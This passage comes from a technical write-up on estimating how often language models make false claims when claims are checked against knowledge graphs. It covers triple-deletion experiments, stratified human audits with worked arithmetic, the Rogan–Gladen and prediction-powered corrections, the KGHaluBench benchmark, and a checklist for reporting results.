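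The study does show that adding a graph to a text checker can move a strict hallucination rate by several points in either direction while the answers stay the same. The size of the change depends heavily on the rule for combining the two sources. The study also measures how far node coverage can exceed pair coverage.

### Deleting triples from one graph

To isolate the effect of coverage, an evaluator would need to vary the number of facts in a single graph. They could delete a random share of BioPortal's triples and rerun the check on the same claims, with the same linker, scoring method, gate and weights. Any scores learned from the graph, such as TransE's, would need retraining after each deletion, because the old scores would still reflect the deleted triples. Repeating each deletion with different random choices would show how much of the change is noise.

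Removing about a third of the covered pairs would bring BioPortal's coverage from 94.2% down to DRKG's 62.7%. If coverage caused the nine-point difference, the rate should then rise from 25.2% to about 34.2%. The fallback rule predicts a much smaller rise. BioPortal lowered the text-only rate by 4.0 points, and with a third fewer covered claims it would lower it by about 2.7:

29.2 − 4.0 × (62.7 ÷ 94.2) = 26.5

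If the rate includes all claims and the graph affects each covered claim equally, coverage would account for 1.3 of the nine points. But in a pipeline that counts every unlinked claim as unsupported, the same deletion would cut the attributable rate by about a third.

Researchers already delete triples to test systems that answer questions from a graph. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) removes randomly chosen "crucial" triples, which lie on the path from a question to its answer. Kang and colleagues used this method at 20% and 40% deletion, with 300 questions in each test set. *OMNIA* (2026), a system for filling gaps in graphs, removes 20% of all triples uniformly and tries to recover them.

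The closest existing design is *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the question, the correct answer and the system fixed, and compares scores before and after deleting some of the evidence. The main comparison removed about 30% of the triples supplied with each of 1,050 questions, in four ways: at random, around the entities named in the question, by relation type, and close to the answer. Deletions close to the answer lowered scores the most. Removing context around the question's entities often made no difference and sometimes improved scores, perhaps because it left less irrelevant material.

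A test of claim checking would need to allow for this. Deleting 30% of a graph won't necessarily lower coverage by 30%, since many of the deleted triples may be unrelated to the claims, and a claim that depends on a chain of two triples is more likely to lose its support than one that needs only one. The evaluator should therefore measure coverage again after each deletion.

Random deletion also doesn't reflect how real graphs are incomplete, because their gaps tend to cluster around obscure or recent subjects. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) tests its system both on graphs with 40% of triples removed at random and on questions about new facts that outdated graphs lack. An evaluator could similarly check claims in two steps, first deleting facts at random to isolate the effect of coverage, then deleting mostly recent or obscure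 facts to see whether the models' ranking changes.

These experiments measure whether a system can still find an answer or restore a fact as the graph shrinks, which it may do from memory or by another route through the graph. None of them rescores a fixed set of model claims against the shrinking graph. Doing so should take little work, since it needs no new answers or human labels.

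## Correcting the score and reporting it

To estimate the share of claims that are false, the evaluator needs people to check some of the claims, because neither the unsupported rate nor the strict rate measures that share. The most dependable way to choose which claims to check is to sample randomly within each label.

### Checking a sample within each label

Suppose a pipeline has labelled 1,000 claims, and people check 250 of them against sources other than the graph:

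| Label | Claims | Checked | False among those checked | Estimated false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | 600 | 100 | 4 | 24 |
| Undetermined | 300 | 100 | 15 | 45 |
| Contradicted | 100 | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 54 | 139 |

Each label's false share counts in proportion to the label's share of all claims:

false rate = 0.60 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.139

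About 13.9% of the claims are therefore false. Dividing the 54 false claims by the 250 checked would give 21.6%, which is too high because people checked half of the contradicted claims but only a sixth of the attributable ones.

If W is a label's share of all claims, q is the false share among its checked claims and n is the number checked, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(sum over labels of W² × q × (1 − q) ÷ n) = 0.034

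The interval is roughly 10.5% to 17.3%. The unsupported rate for the same claims is 40%, nearly three times the estimate. The strict rate of 10% is closer to the estimate, but partly by luck, because two errors partly offset each other. About 30 of the 100 claims labeled contradicted are true, and about 69 false claims have other labels.

This interval treats the label shares as exact. It could be a little narrower (11.0% to 16.8%) if it only had to cover these 1,000 claims, because people have already checked a quarter of them. It should be a little wider (10.3% to 17.5%) if it is meant to cover the model's answers to such questions in general, because another 1,000 claims would have slightly different label shares.

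All three intervals assume that errors are independent, but claims from the same answer often go wrong together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in peer reviews of 82 papers by resampling whole papers 10,000 times, recalculating the result each time and reporting the middle 95% of results. An evaluator can resample whole answers in the same way.

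### Choosing which claims to check

Checks are most useful for labels that cover many claims and contain a mixture of true and false ones. In this example, the ideal division of 250 checks would be about 109 attributable, 99 undetermined and 42 contradicted. The division in the table is close to this, and it is as precise as checking about 406 claims drawn at random from the whole set.

Nobody knows the ideal division in advance, and guessing it from automatic scores is risky. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on model outputs that people had already labelled in full. These included answers from 19 question-answering systems, labelled for whether the cited evidence supported them. Grouping outputs by automatic score before sampling clearly helped. On human preference data, sampling without these groups raised the mean squared error by 7%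 to 62%.

Moving labels towards the groups with the most uncertain scores reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems but raised it by 72% for another. For that system, the rule had cut the highest-scoring group from 25 labels to five, although people judged only 77% of that group's answers to be supported. Liu and colleagues recommend starting by sampling each group in proportion to its size.

In the worked example, a proportional sample would contain 150, 75 and 25 claims, and the margin would rise only from 3.4 to 3.6 points. Checking just 20 attributable claims because they seem safe would raise it to 5.7 points. Even if people found nothing false in 100 attributable claims, about 3% of all attributable claims, or 18 of the 600, could plausibly be false.

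The pipeline can also bias the people who check its output. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) studied whether the films, toys and businesses that models recommended were in a given catalogue. In an early round of checks, the annotator saw only the catalogue entries retrieved by the automatic matcher under test. This hid the matcher's misses, so on one catalogue it appeared to find every genuine item. Ravikumar discarded those labels. The replacement form drew on a wider search but displayed an automatic verdict, which may have influenced the annotator. People who check claims should look for evidence themselves and should not see the pipeline's verdict.

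### Claims that nobody can settle

Suppose that the 100 undetermined claims turn out to be 15 false, 80 true and five that the checkers can't settle. Each sampled claim stands for three in the full set, so each unsettled one could add 0.3 percentage points to the estimate:

- If all five are true, the false rate is 13.9%.
- If all five are false, it is 0.60 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.70, or 15.4%.

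With sampling error included at both ends, the range is about 10.5% to 18.9%. Dropping the five claims would give a single figure of 14.1%, but this assumes that they are false as often as the rest. That assumption is hard to defend, because an invented detail about an obscure person is the kind of claim that leaves no evidence either way.

### Solving the formula for the truth rate

Another approach is to estimate the truth rate from the attributable rate itself. Rearranging the formula for A gives:

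p = (A − f) ÷ (c × s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here, c × s corresponds to the test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and 1 − f to its specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly clears).

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected figure is 2.4%. But its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so an ordinary 95% interval would run from below zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people, with one false positive among them.

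For the earlier model with 95% true claims, A was 0.4855, f was 0.02 and c × s was 0.51. The correction recovers the right answer:

p = (0.4855 − 0.02) ÷ (0.51 − 0.02) = 0.95

A small mistake in c × s changes the result a lot:

| Value used for c × s | Estimated truth rate |
|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1.06 |
| 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 0.56 | 0.86 |

An evaluator can tell that a truth rate of 1.06 is wrong because it is above 1, but could easily miss the error in 0.86, which implies nearly three times as many false claims as there really are. Errors of this size are easy to make, since the earlier coverage estimate from 120 true claims had a margin of error of nine points. Some researchers replace impossible values with the nearest possible one, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for negative estimates. An evaluator who does this should still report the original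 value, because it shows that the inputs are inconsistent with the score.

### When the correction is too fragile

The correction divides by c × s − f, so it magnifies every error when the graph has low coverage or the pipeline matches poorly. It also fails when one of the inputs is estimated from only a few labels. Ravikumar had only three human-labelled titles that were missing from the film catalogue, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates for films were negative.

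Correction also can't recover errors that the pipeline never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automatic judges for customer-transaction agents, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects and people confirmed 23. The corrected estimate was zero or less because the judge had given no signal to adjust. The same would happen to a strict rate from a pipeline that never labelled any claim contradicted. The study also warns against mixing units. An error rate measured on whole answers, for instance, can't correct a score calculated from single claims.

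The most serious risk is using another model's error rates. Edwards and colleagues stress that sensitivity and specificity must carry over from the validation data to the new study. A medical test may behave similarly in two groups of patients, but c depends directly on what a model writes about. In the earlier comparison of obscure and famous subjects, c × s was 0.45 for the first model and 0.72 for the second. Correcting the first model's score with the second model's figure would give a truth rate of 0.59 instead of the real 0.95.

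Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind when language models graded answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. Correcting both models' scores with a shared set of error rates put Gemma 21.8 points behind with one judge and 33.0 points behind with another, and both intervals excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the intervals to about 100 points or more.

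The correction is therefore best used when coverage is high, c × s and f come from large samples of the same model's claims, and a rough answer is enough. An evaluator can also use it to test assumptions by trying every plausible value of c × s and seeing how much the truth rate changes.

### Combining the score with human labels

A more basic objection to using the correction here is that measuring c × s requires a sample of the model's claims that people have found to be true, and collecting that sample already shows what share of the claims are true. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when an automatic judge with this correction is more precise than the human labels alone. If the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, it has to be correct more than 85% of the time even in the most favourable case, where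 half the answers are right. When 95% of the answers are right, their formula puts the required accuracy at about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. It starts from the automatic score for all the claims and adds the average error found in a randomly chosen, human-checked sample:

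p = A for all claims + average of (human label − automatic label) in the sample

Here a human label is 1 for true and 0 for false, and an automatic label is 1 for attributable and 0 for unsupported. The method needs no separate estimates of c, s or f. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples it varies less than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the automatic labels by a weight, λ, so that they count for less when they predict the human labels badly:

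p = human average in the sample + λ × (A for the other claims − A in the sample)

Here are the expected margins for the model with 95% true claims, if the pipeline scores 10,000 claims and people check another 400:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±10.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.0 |
| PPI++ | ±2.1 |

The graph's 10,000 verdicts add almost nothing to the 400 human ones, because knowing a claim's label barely changes the chance that it is true. About 90% of unsupported claims are true, compared with 99.8% of attributable ones. PPI++ therefore gives the graph's verdicts a weight of only about 0.09 and relies mostly on the human ones.

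Labels help more when they separate true claims from false ones. In the audit of 1,000 claims, 70% of the contradicted claims were false but only 4% of the attributable ones were, so sampling within labels made 250 checks about as informative as 406 without it. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) corrects the automatic score separately within each group and reports narrower intervals than either human labels alone or the ungrouped method. But after Liu and colleagues divided outputs into ten score groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. For most evaluators, the simple weighted average from the audit will be enough.

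Other versions may save labels on some tasks. On one group of tasks, *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports intervals 85% as wide as those from human labels alone, compared with 93% for earlier methods. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next. Most other methods assume that the choice of items to label doesn't depend on previous results.

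Prediction-powered inference also requires the checked sample to resemble the claims being scored. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the sample comes from data with a different truth rate, but that the Rogan–Gladen correction does not if the judge's error rates stay the same. This is an advantage when the judge is stable, but a graph's coverage will probably change with the subjects of the claims. Drawing a fresh sample from each model's own claims avoids the problem for both methods.

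### Scoring only the claims the graph covers

Some evaluators may prefer to redesign the test so that missing facts matter less. The simplest option is to exclude claims the graph can't judge. In the audited example, dropping the 300 undetermined claims leaves 700, of which 100 (14.3%) are contradicted. This happens to be close to the estimated false rate of 13.9%, but it wouldn't be if more of the undetermined claims were fabricated. The match also depends on the number of false claims marked attributable nearly equalling the number of true claims marked contradicted.

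A stricter version decides which claims to score before looking at the verdicts, for example by keeping only claims where the graph has at least one value for the same subject and relation. Only two of the five claims about Lena Hart, her birthplace and occupation, would count. Both are supported, so the answer would score 1.00 instead of 0.40. The answer with the wrong birth year and the invented prize would also score 1.00.

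This option doesn't measure claims that the graph doesn't cover, where a model may be most likely to invent things. A made-up person or prize has no entry in the graph, so the rule would exclude claims about it. The resulting score applies only to well-documented facts, and any report of it should include the number of excluded claims.

### Sending undetermined claims to text

The evaluator can instead look for the missing evidence elsewhere. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language* (2025) describes a system that first looks up a claim in DBpedia and searches the web only when the graph has too little information. The system scored an F1 of 0.93 on FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia. That score covers only claims labelled supported or refuted, not those labelled "not enough information", which most resemble the undetermined claims in an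 attributable rate.

Text search also produces errors. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), one system gave the wrong result for 78 of 293 claims. It returned "not enough information" for 34 claims labelled supported or refuted in the benchmarks, although it already had all the reference evidence for 33 of them. It also gave a definite verdict on 15 claims labelled undecidable in the benchmark. One of the errors was on a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County had been declared by 11 March 2020. The system found a passage stating that there were no confirmed cases on that date, but an extra review step, triggered by the word "declared", rejected the refutation.

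A language model that judges the evidence may also fill gaps from memory. *GraphCheck* (2025) allows this in one of its stages because it can confirm true claims when retrieval fails. But when the judge evaluates another model, both may have learned the same falsehood, which the judge could then accept. The deletion test described earlier, in which the evaluator removes the supporting evidence and reruns the check, would show how often the judge relies on memory.

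Even a perfect search would not correct the other two labels. In the audited example, it would find the 45 false claims among the 300 undetermined ones. Adding the 100 contradicted claims would give a false rate of 14.5%, but that figure would still include 30 true claims and omit 24 false claims that the graph appeared to support. Web pages also change, so a later run may return different evidence. The evaluator should save the retrieved pages and report how many claims each source settled.

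### Writing questions from the graph

A third option is to start from facts in the graph and ask the model for them, which ensures that the graph covers every fact requested. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Wikidata. It picks a random entity, favouring less common types, chooses three facts about it, and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes them. One example asks for an overview of Robin Williams that includes his occupation, place of birth and children.

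The program checks each response in two stages. In the first, a small language model identifies responses that decline to answer, and the program compares the rest with the entity's Wikipedia description, giving 70% of the weight to similarity in meaning and 30% to shared words. A response that scores too low counts as a hallucination about the whole entity. If a response passes, the second stage turns each of the three triples into a sentence and uses an entailment model and language models to check whether the response states it.

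This gives two hallucination rates, one for breadth of knowledge and one for depth:

HaluBOK = responses that fail the first check ÷ responses that don't decline

HaluDOK = requested facts marked incorrect ÷ requested facts in responses that pass the first check

Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models, each on ten sets of 150 questions. The last column below is calculated from the three published rates:

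| Model | Declined | HaluBOK | HaluDOK | Requested facts given correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% | 63% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5% | 60.2% | 51.7% | 19% |

GPT-5 mini had the lowest HaluBOK of all 25 models, but it declined half the questions and supplied about half as many of the requested facts as GPT-5. Neither rate includes the questions a model declined. The benchmark's separate accuracy score gives one point out of three for declining.

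HaluDOK counts an omitted fact as incorrect, so it doesn't measure the rate of false claims. A response that left out Williams's children would lose a point without stating anything untrue. The check also covers only three facts, so the other details in a 200-word overview could be invented without affecting HaluDOK.

### How well KGHaluBench agrees with people

Nine students made 900 judgements to test the two checks. The first check matched their judgements 79.19% of the time and the second 87.74%. For the second check, the students judged whether a response stated a given fact, not whether the fact was true, so errors in Wikidata don't lower that figure.

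The 79.19% comes from a similarity threshold of 0.750. The researchers preferred a threshold of 0.700, which agreed with people 77.98% of the time but wrongly rejected fewer good responses. The two look almost equivalent, yet the published precision and recall imply very different hallucination rates for the 495 responses in this part of the test:

| Judge | Responses rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
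| People | 290 | 58.6% |
| Threshold of 0.750 | 297 | 60.0% |
| Threshold of 0.700 | 203 | 41.0% |

At 0.750, the wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly cancel out. At 0.700, the check accepts far more responses than people do, which would make HaluBOK too low if the same pattern held in the full benchmark. Ravikumar therefore recommends choosing a matcher by its net bias (the difference between its overall rate and the human rate) when the aim is to publish a rate. Agreement on individual items matters more for finding which answers are wrong.

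Writing questions from the graph gives a fair test of whether models know particular facts, but it doesn't show what they write when users ask their own questions. The questions also favour subjects that the graph covers well. KGHaluBench discards entities with fewer than three suitable facts, and Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata under-represents non-English entities and marginalised topics.

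### What to report

A reader can interpret an attributable rate only with enough detail to see what the evaluator counted and what the graph could support. A report should include:

- the graph, and the date of the copy used
- the splitter, with its prompt and model version
- the rule for each label, and whether the rate pools claims or averages over answers
- the shares of all three labels
- the number of claims per answer
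- the number of questions the model declined, and how the score treats them
- coverage by topic
- the number of claims people checked and found false under each label, with any they couldn't settle
- the estimated false rate and its interval

Fiedler adds that the report should state whether a score is raw or corrected, which sources of uncertainty the interval includes, and whether the correction uses the same error rates for every model compared. If it does, the evaluator should show that the rates are similar across those models.

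Here is the list filled in for the 1,000 audited claims, with invented details for the parts of the test not described above:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Graph | Wikidata, copy of 1 November 2026 |
| Splitter | FActScore's prompt with a fixed model version; repeated claims counted once |
| Label rule | Attributable only with full support; contradicted only for relations that allow one value; otherwise undetermined |
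| Label shares | 60% attributable, 30% undetermined, 10% contradicted; claims pooled |
| Claims per answer | 10 on average, from 100 answers |
| Abstentions | 20 of 120 questions, excluded from the score |
| Coverage of true claims | 82% ± 8 points for well-known people and 62% ± 10 for others, from 100 claims each |
| False claims in the audit | 4 of 100 attributable, 15 of 100 undetermined, 35 of 50 contradicted; none unsettled |
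| Estimated false rate | 13.9%, with a 95% interval of 10.5% to 17.3% |
| Uncertainty included | Sampling of claims within labels; not variation between answers |

The main result would then be that about 14% of the model's claims were false. The 60% attributable rate would be a separate result, giving the share of claims that this copy of Wikidata supported.
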